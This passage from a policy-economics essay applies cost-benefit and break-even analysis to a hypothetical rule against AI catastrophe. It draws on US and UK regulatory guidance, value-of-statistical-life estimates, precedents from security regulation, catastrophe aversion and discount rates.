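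| Expected value, if the rule cuts the probability by 1 in 10,000 | $340 billion | 3.4 |
| Expected value, if the rule cuts the probability by 1 in 100,000 | $34 billion | 0.34 |
| Unmonetisable national security benefit | None, described in words | 0 |

The most likely outcome is a poor basis for this decision because it leaves out the event the rule is meant to prevent. The expected values include that event, but calculating them requires an estimate of its probability and a monetary value for deaths. The Treasury's value of a prevented fatality, its counterpart to the VSL, is meant only for small changes in risk.

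Treating the benefit as unmonetisable avoids both estimates. The analyst could report a ratio of zero, describe the danger and still recommend the rule. This is an advantage over a strict monetary test, which counts a benefit without a price as nothing. However, the same description could accompany a rule that cost ten times as much, so ministers cannot tell from it how much safety they are buying or when a rule costs too much.

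An analyst can narrow that gap by calculating a switching value, the Treasury's term for a break-even point. The Green Book also suggests this for benefits that can't be monetised. Analysts should then use past evidence to explain whether the switching value is likely, but they would have very little for an AI catastrophe.

The Treasury also requires every shortlist to include business as usual, its name for the baseline. It warns that underestimating the risks of business as usual makes government action look less attractive than it should. An analyst can therefore insist on describing the danger from unregulated AI alongside the cost of the rule. This partly answers Livermore's complaint that regulators never have to account for inaction, but it applies only once a department has started work on a proposal.

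The guidance is less useful for choosing between risks. Analysts should compare benefit-cost ratios only among options that meet the same objective. They can use the ratios to rank different ways to make AI safer, but not to decide whether the government should spend its next £1 billion on AI safety or pandemic preparedness. Ministers make that choice when they set objectives. The main figures would also count only effects on UK residents.

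Departments must normally review a regulation within five years, but a rule against a rare disaster would be difficult to evaluate by then. Suppose a rule halves the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The chance of five years with no catastrophe is 99.5% without the rule and 99.75% with it, so five years without one would be almost no evidence that the rule worked. Reviewers would need other evidence, such as how many dangerous models safety tests had caught before release. The UK government requires departments to consider, while they are still designing a rule, what data they will need to review it, so an AI regulator could start collecting that data from the first day.

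## Break-even analysis: how small a risk reduction would justify a rule

Both US and UK guidance let an official who doesn't know how much a rule would reduce a risk use break-even analysis to work out how much it would have to. For a rule that prevents deaths, the formula is:

break-even cut in probability = cost of the rule ÷ (deaths in the catastrophe × value per life)

The break-even risk reduction is the rule's cost divided by the monetary loss from the catastrophe. If the rule cuts the probability of the catastrophe by more than this, its expected benefit exceeds its cost.

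### Why the answer depends on the size of the catastrophe

If the catastrophe would kill every US resident, the $100 billion example rule needs to reduce its probability by 1 in 34,000 to break even, as calculated earlier, or about 0.003 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill one million people, the loss is $10 trillion, and the rule needs to reduce the probability by 1 percentage point, 340 times as much.

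The cost is the same in both cases, so the break-even cut rises in proportion as the number of deaths falls:

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Loss at $10 million per life | Break-even cut in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100 billion | 100 percentage points |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | 1 percentage point |
| 34 million (a tenth of US residents) | $340 trillion | 0.03 percentage points |
| 340 million (all US residents) | $3,400 trillion | 0.003 percentage points |

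In the top row, the rule breaks even only if the disaster is certain without it and impossible with it. In the bottom row, a reduction in risk too small to observe is enough. Supporters of the rule therefore have a reason to talk about extinction, and opponents about smaller disasters. The value per life matters in the same way, since halving it would double every figure in the last column that isn't already at 100.

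These figures are percentage points, not shares of the existing risk. If the chance of extinction is 1% without the rule, the rule has to lower it to 0.997% to break even, a cut of about 0.3% of the existing risk. If the chance of a million-death catastrophe is 10%, the rule has to lower it to 9%, a cut of a tenth. If that chance is only 0.5%, the rule can't break even on that catastrophe alone, even if it eliminates the risk.

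A real rule would probably reduce the chance of several kinds of disaster, and those benefits can be added together. Suppose the example rule cut the chance of a million deaths by half a percentage point and, separately, the chance of extinction by 1 in 68,000. Each cut is worth $50 billion, so together they would cover the rule's cost, though neither would alone.

### How US security agencies have used the method

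Agencies that write rules against terrorism have a similar problem, because large attacks are rare and nobody can say with confidence how many a new rule would stop. *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* notes that security rules have largely not undergone the kind of analysis that is routine for transport and environmental rules, and examines the break-even calculations that the Department of Homeland Security uses instead.

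The Department of Homeland Security's Transportation Security Administration (TSA) did a break-even analysis for airport body scanners. TSA's 2013 proposal for the scanner rule gave no break-even figure. The Mercatus Center, a research center that favors free markets, criticized TSA for offering anecdotes and references to classified reports instead of estimating how much the scanners reduced the risk. In response to public comments, TSA added the calculation to the final rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016).

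The scanners cost about $205 million a year. TSA imagined a bomber destroying each of five types of aircraft and added up the deaths, at $9.1 million each, the price of a new aircraft and the cost of the emergency response. It then divided each total by the yearly cost of the scanners. Three of the five results were:

| Aircraft destroyed | Loss from the attack | Scanners break even if they prevent |
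|---|---|---|
| Airbus A380 | $4.8 billion | One attack every 23.5 years |
| Boeing 777-200 | $2.8 billion | One attack every 13.6 years |
| Boeing 737-700 | $1.1 billion | One attack every 5.25 years |

TSA left out wider economic damage, such as losses from people becoming afraid to fly, so the true thresholds are probably easier to meet. On the other hand, an attack counts toward the total only if it would have succeeded without the scanners, which excludes any bomber the police would have caught anyway. TSA still listed the rule's benefits as unquantified.

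The result of a break-even analysis depends heavily on how the analyst sets up the calculation. One example is a rule that specified which documents people needed to enter the United States by land from elsewhere in the Western Hemisphere. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, compared the rule's cost with the expected yearly loss from all terrorism in the country. They took their estimate of that loss from an insurance-industry model that covers thousands of possible attacks and weights each by its probability.

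The government's preferred version of the rule cost $360 million a year, and the expected loss from terrorism was $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on how the analyst valued casualties. To break even, the rule would therefore have to reduce that loss by 7% to 13%. When LaTourrette and Willis also varied the level of the threat and used a lower measure of the cost of injuries, the range widened to between 3.5% and 35%.

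They then redid the calculation for a single kind of attack, the detonation of a nuclear device. In the model, the average loss from a detonation was $42 billion, so the rule would break even if it prevented one every 100 years. With the model's worst-case loss of $625 billion, preventing one every 1,400 years would be enough. Whether the rule could do either depends on how often detonations would happen without it, so this test is not necessarily easier to meet than removing a tenth of all terrorism. If terrorists would manage a detonation only every 10,000 years, the rule could not prevent enough of them to break even on this benefit alone.

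LaTourrette and Willis think single scenarios work best for rules aimed at a particular weapon or target. For broader measures they prefer to use the total risk, partly because terrorists who find one target protected may choose another. Similarly, if an AI rule covers only some developers or kinds of model, dangerous work could move to those it doesn't cover.

The departments responsible for the final rule on land and sea crossings used break-even analysis. According to GAO, the auditing office of Congress, they estimated that the rule would cost $3.3 billion over 14 years and calculated how much it would have to reduce the risk to justify that cost.

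A more recent case, and one closer to AI, is the cybersecurity rule for ships and ports that the Coast Guard issued in January 2025, which costs about $139 million a year (Federal Register, 2025). The Coast Guard said it could not estimate how many attacks the required safeguards would prevent, how much damage those attacks would do, or what firms would have done without the rule, so it did not put a dollar value on the benefits.

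The Coast Guard described a 2017 cyberattack that cost a global shipping company nearly $300 million. Based on that loss alone, the rule would break even if it prevented one such attack about every 26 months. Including the damage to the company's customers and other businesses would make the threshold easier to meet, but the Coast Guard could not quantify that damage.

### Posner's inverse method

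Richard Posner, an American judge who wrote widely on law and economics, ran the calculation backward. His 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* covers asteroid impacts, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. Posner argued that all four deserved more attention than they were getting and that cost-benefit analysis could help assess them, as Parson (2007) explains in *The Big One*, a review of the book.

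For asteroids, he started from a probability. Insurance Journal (2017) reports that he used a yearly chance of 1 in 250,000 for an impact that kills 1.5 billion people, and a value of $2 million per life. The loss from such an impact would be $3,000 trillion, so the expected loss is $12 billion a year.

For bioterrorism, Posner calculated the probability of an attack implied by government spending. According to Reason magazine's report on one of his talks, he valued the loss from a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $700 trillion, or $7 million per life, and added $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. Dividing $2 billion by $1,000 trillion gives a yearly probability of 1 in 500,000. Posner thought the real probability was much higher, which would suggest that the government was spending too little.

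The method treats the spending as if it removed the whole risk. If the $2 billion removed only 1% of it, the spending would be justified only if the yearly probability of a disaster were at least 1 in 5,000. A small budget may mean that officials think a disaster is very unlikely, but it may also mean that they don't know how to prevent one. Livermore's account of how agencies choose their work suggests another explanation, that nobody made the comparison.

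To apply the method to AI, an analyst needs a figure for yearly spending on AI safety. Any such figure depends on what counts as safety work, so this example assumes $1 billion a year in the United States. That spending implies a yearly probability of 1 in 3.4 million for a catastrophe that kills every resident, or 1 in 340,000 for one that kills a tenth of them.

AI experts give much higher probabilities than that. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast for slow AI progress is a 0.08% chance by 2030 of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, or roughly 1 in 5,000 a year. If such a catastrophe killed a tenth of US residents, the expected loss would be about $68 billion a year.

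These numbers imply only that the $1 billion is worth spending if it removes at least 1.5% of the risk. They don't show that $1 billion is too little, as Posner would presumably have concluded. Whether to spend a second billion depends on how much more risk it would remove, which the first billion's results may not predict well.

### Estimating what a rule would achieve

Neither version of the calculation estimates how much a given measure lowers the risk. LaTourrette and Willis describe three ways to estimate this for security rules: evaluating a program's results, modeling its effects and asking experts.

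Only evaluation produces direct evidence, and for extinction there will never be any results to evaluate. An agency could measure a proxy, such as how often a required test catches a model that engineers have deliberately made dangerous, but it would still have to guess how well the test would catch models that are unintentionally dangerous. A simulation like those discussed earlier would need the same guess as an input.

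Experts could give separate probabilities for worlds with and without the rule. The survey of 272 experts described earlier came fairly close, since its questions covered both business as usual and a world with pragmatic safeguards. However, those safeguards were a broad set of actions by governments and firms, and an agency needs an estimate for its own rule.

Another approach is to look at what earlier programs spent per unit of risk they removed. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* uses this approach to estimate the cost of cutting the probability of extinction by 0.01%. It picks two examples for which information was available, one of them defense against asteroids and comets, and lists numerous limitations. An object more than 10 kilometers across would probably cause human extinction, but the chance of an impact in any given century is about 0.0001%. The entire risk is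 a hundredth of the 0.01% cut, so the estimate requires a long extrapolation. The cost of finding asteroids with telescopes is also probably a poor guide to the cost of making AI safer.

Breaking the question into steps helps more. The table does this for the example rule with invented inputs, one set from an optimist and one from a pessimist:

| Step | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction without the rule | 1% | 1% |
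| Share of that risk from developers the rule covers | 50% | 20% |
| Share of the covered risk where developers comply | 80% | 50% |
| Share of the risk the safeguards remove when developers comply | 20% | 1% |
| Cut in the probability of extinction | 0.08 percentage points | 0.001 percentage points |
| Expected benefit | $2.7 trillion | $34 billion |

The two agree on the chance of extinction but differ by a factor of 80 on the benefit. Most of the gap comes from the fourth row, the effect of the safeguards, which is also the hardest to check. An agency could study which developers a rule would reach, and inspections could show how many comply.

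The agency can then apply break-even analysis to the fourth row alone. To break even, the safeguards have to remove about 0.7% of the risk from developers who comply if the other inputs are the optimist's, and about 3% if they are the pessimist's. I find these thresholds more useful than the figure of 1 in 34,000, because engineers who have worked with the safeguards can at least argue about whether the safeguards remove 3% of a risk.

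### Packages that pass while some of their parts fail

A critic can fairly object that these numbers are all guesses and should not decide whether to spend $100 billion. But uncertainty alone doesn't make a rule worse, because an honest guess could as easily be too low as too high. The greater worry is that the people who make the estimates often care about the result.

An agency can respond by giving a range of estimates and showing where the threshold lies relative to it. If informed people's estimates of the reduction in extinction risk run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the example rule passes across the whole range and the agency doesn't need a better estimate. If the range includes values on both sides of the threshold, as in the earlier sensitivity analysis, the agency can't tell whether the rule passes.

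Even a reliable estimate for the whole rule can hide a bad part. Suppose the example rule has three parts with these costs and effects:

| Part of the rule | Cost | Cut in extinction risk | Expected benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $10 billion | 1 in 34,000 | $100 billion | $90 billion |
| Testing before release | $30 billion | 1 in 85,000 | $40 billion | $10 billion |
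| Licenses for large training runs | $60 billion | 1 in 340,000 | $10 billion | −$50 billion |
| Whole rule | $100 billion | About 1 in 23,000 | $150 billion | $50 billion |

The whole rule easily passes the break-even test, but dropping the licenses would double its net benefit to $100 billion. The agency should therefore calculate a separate break-even figure for each part of the rule, and for stricter and looser versions of each part.

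The parts of a rule can also depend on one another. Testing may achieve very little if the government has no power to block the release of a model that fails, and a licensing system might provide that power. In that case the agency should compare whole combinations, with and without licensing, instead of adding separate estimates for each part.

A part of a rule that fails the break-even test may still be worth a trial. Suppose the $10 billion benefit from licenses is an average of two possibilities: a 10% chance that they work well and are worth $100 billion, and a 90% chance that they do nothing. The agency shouldn't spend $60 billion on licenses with that expected benefit. But if a $1 billion pilot with a few developers could show whether licenses work, it would give the agency a 10% chance of finding a measure with a net benefit of $40 billion. That chance is worth $4 billion, four times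 the cost of the pilot. Even if the pilot detected working licenses only half the time, it would be worth $2 billion, provided it never made useless licenses look effective.

However, the pilot would have to measure something relevant to extinction risk, and a trial with a few cooperative companies may provide little evidence of how licenses would work on a reluctant one.

### Judging whether a rule meets the threshold

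LaTourrette and Willis write that break-even analysis "tells us only what a regulation needs to achieve". An official still has to decide whether the rule will achieve it, even when the threshold is as small as 1 in 34,000 and almost any serious rule seems bound to meet it. Plenty of rules have no effect at all on the danger they are meant to reduce, so they would not meet any threshold.

Both an agency and the companies opposing its rule would find it hard to show whether the rule cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 34,000, so the decision may depend on who has the burden of proof. Executive Order 12866 puts that burden on the agency but doesn't specify how sure the agency has to be.

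LaTourrette and Willis also argue that a measure that limits the worst possible losses may be justifiable even when its expected benefit is below its cost, if those losses would be catastrophic or irreversible. An official who accepts this argument needs another way to decide when a rule costs too much.

The officials who approved the airport scanners could compare the break-even rate of one prevented attack every 5 to 24 years with known plots, such as the attempt to blow up an American airliner with a non-metallic explosive on Christmas Day 2009. Even this evidence was indirect, because the flight had left from abroad, where TSA's scanners would not have screened the bomber. For a threshold of 1 in 34,000 for human extinction, officials would have only the experts' reasons for thinking that a particular safeguard would work.

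## The value of a statistical life and whether it extends to whole populations

The break-even threshold of 1 in 34,000 depends on a VSL of $10 million. Economists estimate that figure from choices in which one person accepts or avoids a small risk of dying while everyone else lives on. Extinction would kill everyone at once, and the risk of it may not be small.

### How economists estimate the figure

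Most estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) come from wages. Suppose two jobs need the same skills, but one kills 2 in 10,000 of its workers each year and the other kills 1 in 10,000. If the more dangerous job pays $1,000 a year more, then each year 10,000 workers in it together earn an extra $10 million and suffer one extra death, so the VSL is $10 million.

Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists use a regression to separate the effect of danger from the rest:

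annual wage = a + b × yearly risk of death + effects of education, experience, industry and so on

The coefficient b, the extra pay per unit of risk, is the VSL. If dangerous jobs are also dirty or tiring and the data don't show it, the estimate can wrongly include extra pay for discomfort. Wages also can't reflect risks that workers don't know about.

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking people directly what they would pay to reduce a risk. A researcher might offer a hypothetical device that cuts the yearly risk of a fatal accident from 4 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. If people would pay $800 for it on average, the VSL is $8 million. They should pay about $1,600 for a device that cuts the risk by twice as much, but the amounts they state often rise by much less. The estimated VSL therefore depends on the size of the risk reduction in the question.

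The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) bases its value of a statistical life on 26 estimates, 21 from wages and five from surveys, that range from $1.3 million to $30 million in 2022 dollars (EPA 2024). The agency fits a statistical distribution to them and uses its mean, $10.7 million.

Joseph Aldy, a peer reviewer of the 2023 circular, pointed out that EPA's 26 sources all date from before 1992 and that five of them concern other countries (Aldy, Blomquist and colleagues, 2023, *Individual Peer Reviewer Comments on Proposed OMB Circular No. A-4*). None of the wage studies could use the better records of workplace deaths that the government began collecting in 1992. He considers this a serious weakness because VSL accounts for the vast majority of the benefits that federal agencies express in dollars.

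### The current official values

Other departments use newer research and get higher figures. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026), written for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), sets a central value of $14.1 million and a range around it.

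The UK counterpart, the value of a prevented fatality, is roughly £2 million in transport appraisals. It combines lost output and medical costs with a larger sum for the human loss, which researchers estimated from surveys about road accidents.

| Body | Value per death avoided | Prices | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | 2025 | Guidance from 2013, updated for prices and real incomes |
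| HHS | $14.1 million (range $6.6 million to $21.5 million) | 2025 | A literature review, updated the same way |
| EPA | $10.7 million | 2022 | 26 estimates published before 1992 |
| UK transport appraisal | About £2 million | Recent years | Surveys |

EPA's value would be about $12 million in 2025 prices. HHS assumes that VSL grows in line with real earnings, so its central value for a death avoided in 2035 is $15.6 million. An analysis of a rule that prevents a catastrophe ten years from now would therefore use a higher value per life, before discounting.

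The choice among these figures matters only moderately for the example rule. With the HHS central value, the rule would break even if it reduced extinction risk by about 1 in 48,000. With the low and high HHS values, the break-even reductions are about 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 73,000. These differ by a factor of about three, whereas the three risk reductions tested in the earlier sensitivity analysis differed by a factor of a hundred.

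### EPA's decision on two air pollutants

*E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (The New York Times, January 2026) reported that EPA would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles (soot). Citing an email, it said the change would apply to every proposal from EPA's air office. The policy first appeared in EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a final rule on power-plant turbines.

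The report was right about the dollar values, but EPA disputes the claim in the headline. A spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that not monetizing the health effects did not mean ignoring them. The agency says it will keep estimating emissions and return to dollar values when it trusts its models enough. For the turbine rule, EPA gave the cost in dollars but the pollution in tons. According to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, the 2024 proposal had estimated health benefits of up to $670 million, and the final rule had no such estimate.

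EPA's stated reason was that its earlier figures gave the public a false sense of precision. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that EPA had published ranges and sensitivity analyses for decades and that expert panels had repeatedly endorsed its methods. They also note that the turbine analysis devotes only six lines to uncertainty about costs. I think this is their strongest point, because if uncertainty is a reason to leave out an estimate, that should apply to costs as well as benefits.

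The omission could affect much larger decisions. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* puts the added air-pollution harm from repealing standards for light-duty vehicles and power plants at about $780 billion. In KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), environmental law professor Richard Revesz warns that officials find it easier to ignore a benefit without a dollar value. The legal effect is narrower because, as Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains, the Clean Air Act requires EPA to set standards without weighing industry's costs against monetized health benefits. The dollar comparisons come from executive orders.

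Federal agencies still use VSL. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a web page updated two weeks after the reports, still recommends the agency's standard value for analyses that quantify deaths avoided. HHS issued its new figures in March. In February, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance on VSL and returned to an earlier method, which it described as consistent with other agencies' methods.

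EPA's reasoning would still matter for AI if other agencies adopted it. Researchers have studied fine particles for decades and can compare death rates in cleaner and dirtier cities. If that evidence is too uncertain to support a dollar value, surveys of AI researchers surely are too. An analysis of the example rule would then show a cost of $100 billion and no monetized benefit.

### Why the figure fits only small risks

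EPA says its policies generally bring "marginal changes in relatively small risks". A simple model shows what happens when the change is large.

Suppose a person has lifetime wealth W of $2 million, counting both savings and the present value of future earnings. Economists use the term utility for a numerical measure of how well off someone is. Let the person's utility be W^a if they live and zero if they die, where a is a number between 0 and 1. They face a probability p of dying and can pay x to remove it. The most they would pay is the sum that leaves them exactly as well off as if they had kept the money and taken the risk:

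(W − x)^a = (1 − p) × W^a

Solving for x gives

x = W × [1 − (1 − p)^(1/a)]

When p is very small, x is close to p × W/a. Willingness to pay is then proportional to the risk, and the VSL is W/a. Setting a at 0.2 gives a VSL of $10 million.

The table compares this willingness to pay with the usual method of multiplying the risk by $10 million. The last column is for a person who can't borrow and has to pay out of one year's income of $80,000. It uses the same formula with W = $80,000 and a = 0.008, which keeps the VSL at $10 million for tiny risks.

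| Risk of death removed | Risk × $10 million | Willingness to pay from lifetime wealth | Willingness to pay from a year's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $994 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $98,000 | $57,200 |
| 10% | $1 million | $819,000 | Almost $80,000 |
| 100% | $10 million | $2 million | $80,000 |

At a 0.01% risk, all three methods agree. At 1%, the risk in Jones's calculation, multiplying the risk by VSL is accurate for someone who can spread the payment over a lifetime, but it overstates by about 75% what someone limited to one year's income would pay. At 10%, it overstates that person's payment more than twelvefold.

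The bottom row shows the limit set by wealth. People facing certain death can't pay more than they have, so 340 million residents with $2 million each could pay at most $680 trillion to prevent a certain extinction. The example rule's loss of $3,400 trillion is five times that, so it is best understood as a price per unit of risk multiplied by a very large number of units rather than as an amount people would actually pay.

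Even the $680 trillion figure depends on people being able to spend future earnings today. One person can do this by borrowing from others, and one country can borrow from abroad, but the whole world has nobody to borrow from. If a global safety program had to finish within a year, the resources available would be closer to a year's output than to lifetime wealth.

An alternative measure is how much money people would need to accept a risk, which their wealth doesn't limit. In the model, someone with $2 million would want about $103,000 to accept a 1% risk of death, $1.4 million for a 10% risk and $62 million for a 50% risk. No sum would persuade them to accept certain death. This may be the fairer measure if AI developers are imposing a risk on people who have a right to be safe. For tiny risks, it nearly equals what people would pay to avoid the risk in this model, so the choice of measure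 would hardly affect the example rule.

### What changes when everyone dies together

The value of a statistical life (VSL) assigns the same value to the last death in a population as to the first. At $10 million per life, a disaster that kills 99% of US residents causes a loss of $3,366 trillion, and killing the remaining 1% adds only $34 trillion. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued for the opposite view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone, and said the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war.

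Survivors of a war could rebuild and have descendants, whereas a war that killed everyone would prevent every later generation from existing. How much weight to give those future people is a separate question, closely tied to the discount rate. Extinction would also destroy things that present people care about, such as languages, scientific projects and institutions that they expect to outlast them. Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that many activities would seem less worthwhile to people who knew that humanity would end soon after their natural deaths. If he is right, people have a stake in humanity's survival on top of their wish to go on living, and wage studies can't measure it because no job puts humanity at risk.

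A person's willingness to pay for their own safety could also change, in either direction. Money they don't spend on protection normally passes to their heirs if they die, but it would be worthless in an extinction, which makes spending it on prevention more attractive. If someone values leaving an estate at a fifth of the utility of being alive, and their VSL for an ordinary risk is $10 million, their VSL for an extinction risk would be $12.5 million.

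On the other hand, people pay for safety partly to spare their families grief and lost income, and no family would be left to suffer either if everyone died at once. If that concern makes up a fifth of a person's ordinary VSL of $10 million, removing it would cut the value to $8 million. Wage data can't show which effect is larger.

People will also pay to protect others, but adding those amounts to the total is not always justified. If a parent cares about a child's overall welfare, an analysis that counts the parent's willingness to pay for the child's safety should also count the parent's concern about the child's share of the rule's cost, and the two can cancel out. Concern for others clearly justifies a higher figure only when the parent cares specifically about the child's safety, regardless of what it costs the child.

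### Do people mind deaths more when they come together?

Catastrophe aversion is a preference for avoiding one disaster that kills many people, even when the alternative is many small accidents that kill the same number on average. Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that this conflicts with a preference for sharing risks fairly.

Suppose two people face one of two policies, each of which causes one death on average. Under the first, one named person certainly dies and the other is safe. Under the second, each has an independent 50% chance of dying. The second policy is fairer, but it brings a 25% chance that both die. Anyone who chooses it for its fairness accepts a more variable number of deaths, and a catastrophe-averse person would have to choose the first.

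The conflict is weaker for an AI catastrophe. A rule that prevents 10,000 scattered deaths among 340 million people and a rule that cuts the chance of everyone dying by 1 in 34,000 could each lower every resident's risk by the same amount. A concern for sharing risk fairly then gives no reason to prefer either rule. Someone who dislikes outcomes in which some people die and others live might even object less to a disaster that kills everyone.

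*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich, 2017) reviewed studies of people's attitudes to social risks and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes, 1995), respondents valued preventing a death on the London Underground about 50% more highly than preventing one on the roads. But they did not regard 25 to 30 deaths in one Underground accident as worse than the same number in separate accidents. Their lack of control over the danger seemed to matter more than the number killed at once.

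These results concern accidents that leave almost everyone alive. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the US about extinction for *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Participants said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and one that kills 80% of humanity, or between one that kills 80% and one that kills everyone.

When the researchers put the question plainly, only about 23% chose the second step, from 80% to everyone. The share rose to about half when they prompted participants to think about long-term consequences, and to roughly three-quarters when they told them that survivors would go on to build a very good future. Without these prompts, most people's answers were therefore closer to the VSL calculation than to Parfit's view. The survey measured moral judgments, not willingness to pay, so an agency couldn't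 convert the answers into a dollar premium.

EPA's guidance gives an agency little basis for adjusting VSL for catastrophic risk. It lists whether a risk is ordinary or catastrophic as one of eight features that affect how people perceive a danger, and acknowledges that using the same VSL for risks that differ in these features may cause bias. But EPA's scientific advisers found the evidence strong enough only for adjustments related to timing, such as a delay before the death or growth in incomes. Under the guidance, any other adjustment belongs in a sensitivity analysis.

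Such an analysis would be extremely sensitive. Suppose the loss from a disaster with N deaths is $10 million times N raised to some power. A power of 1 is the ordinary VSL method, a higher power expresses catastrophe aversion, and a lower one means that each extra death in a disaster counts for less. The example rule's break-even point changes as follows:

| Power applied to the number of deaths | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
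|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 1 in 4,800 |
| 1 | 1 in 34,000 |
| 1.1 | About 1 in 240,000 |
| 1.2 | About 1 in 1.7 million |
| 2 | About 1 in 12 trillion |

The power of 2 in the last row has a precedent in a safety criterion that Dutch planners have used for hazardous plants, under which an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times less likely. That may be sensible for accidents with 10 or 100 deaths, but if applied to 340 million deaths, it would justify spending $100 billion on almost anything that might help.

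### Small cuts in a very large risk

The best defense of using the ordinary VSL for the example rule is that each person's risk changes very little. Lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 34,000 lowers each resident's chance of death by the same amount, which is worth $294 to a person whose VSL is $10 million. A family of four would pay $1,176 once, while the press worker in the earlier example would pay $1,200 every year for a 1.2 in 10,000 reduction in the risk of death.

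Official practice is consistent with this defense. In a review of EPA's methods, the agency's science advisers calculated that cutting the average yearly risk of death by one in a million among 310 million people saves 310 statistical lives (EPA (2022)). The calculation is the same whether the deaths would have happened separately or together. EPA also says its rules lower yearly risks by up to 1 in 1,000. All three values in the example rule's sensitivity analysis are smaller than that.

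When the cut in risk is small, a higher starting risk raises willingness to pay only slightly, unless death is already quite likely. In the model, someone who has a 10% chance of dying anyway would pay $327 for the same cut instead of $294, because money they keep is worth nothing to them if they die. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect, and at a starting risk of 50% it doubles willingness to pay.

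The defense fails for measures that would remove a large risk, such as a long worldwide halt to AI development that cut the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points. Multiplying by VSL gives a benefit to US residents of $340 trillion. In the model, they would pay about $278 trillion if they could draw on lifetime wealth, but only $27 trillion if they had to pay out of one year's income. If the halt cost them $50 trillion, whether it passed a cost-benefit test would depend on how they could spread the payments.

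A series of small rules can create the same problem. Suppose an agency proposes 1,000 AI rules, each of which costs $900 per resident and cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000. If each rule's benefits are valued at $1,000 per resident, every rule passes a cost-benefit test on its own. Together the rules cut the risk by 10 percentage points and cost $900,000 per resident, which is more than the $819,000 a person in the model would pay for that reduction, even from lifetime wealth. To avoid this, the agency would have to assess the rules as one program or reduce its estimate of people's remaining wealth after each rule it adopts.

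Parfit's objection also applies when each person's risk is small. The $294 is what a resident would pay to reduce their own risk of death. Someone who also cares about humanity's survival might pay another $50 for the same rule, and if every resident did, the rule's total benefit would rise by $17 billion. An agency could try to measure this extra amount with a survey, but respondents would have to price a 1-in-34,000 change in the chance that humanity survives, and people already struggle to price much simpler changes in their own risk.

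## Discount rates, time horizons and future generations

The example rule's break-even risk reduction of 1 in 34,000 assumes that extinction would be immediate. If extinction would instead come decades from now, an agency would discount the loss, and the rule would have to cut the risk by more to break even. The discount rate also largely determines how much weight later generations get, if the agency counts them at all.

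### The official rates

US agencies report results at discount rates of 3% and 7% under the 2003 circular that OMB reinstated in 2025. The withdrawn 2023 version had replaced both with a single rate of 2%, which fell gradually to 1.1% for effects in the 2160s, according to the National Law Review. In the UK, HM Treasury's *Discounting*, published in February 2026, set a standard rate of 3.5% and a lower rate of 1.5% for effects on health and life. The Treasury cut the standard rate to 3% that autumn.

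Suppose the example rule would prevent an extinction 20 years from now. Its $100 billion cost is already a present value, so discounting shrinks only the benefit:

| Yearly rate | Source of the rate | Value today of $100 in 20 years | Break-even cut in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No discounting | $100 | 0.0029 percentage points |
| 1.5% | UK, health and life | $74 | 0.0040 percentage points |
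| 2% | US, withdrawn 2023 text | $67 | 0.0044 percentage points |
| 3% | US lower rate, new UK standard rate | $55 | 0.0053 percentage points |
| 3.5% | UK, old standard rate | $50 | 0.0059 percentage points |
| 7% | US higher rate | $26 | 0.0114 percentage points |

Raising the discount rate from 2% to 7% makes the threshold 2.6 times as high. That matters, but much less than the hundredfold disagreement about how much the rule would reduce the risk. If extinction were 100 years away, the same change would multiply the threshold by about 120, from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points.

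Rising incomes offset part of the discounting. If VSL grows with earnings by about 1% a year, as HHS assumes, a death 20 years from now is valued about 22% higher than one today, before discounting. With that adjustment, the break-even cut at a 3% discount rate is 0.0044 percentage points, the same as at 2% without the adjustment.

The higher US discount rate already affects ordinary disaster prevention. Michael Baker International's *BRIC 2026 Webinar* (2026), a consultancy's briefing on federal grants for disaster resilience, states that the rate for applicants' cost-benefit analyses is back at 7%, so they will need to show stronger and more immediate benefits than before.

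### What the UK rate contains

The Treasury built its 3.5% rate from a formula:

discount rate = δ + L + μg

The first term, δ, is impatience, a preference for having benefits sooner even if nobody's income changes. The Treasury sets δ at 0.5% and L, an allowance for "catastrophic risk", at 1%.

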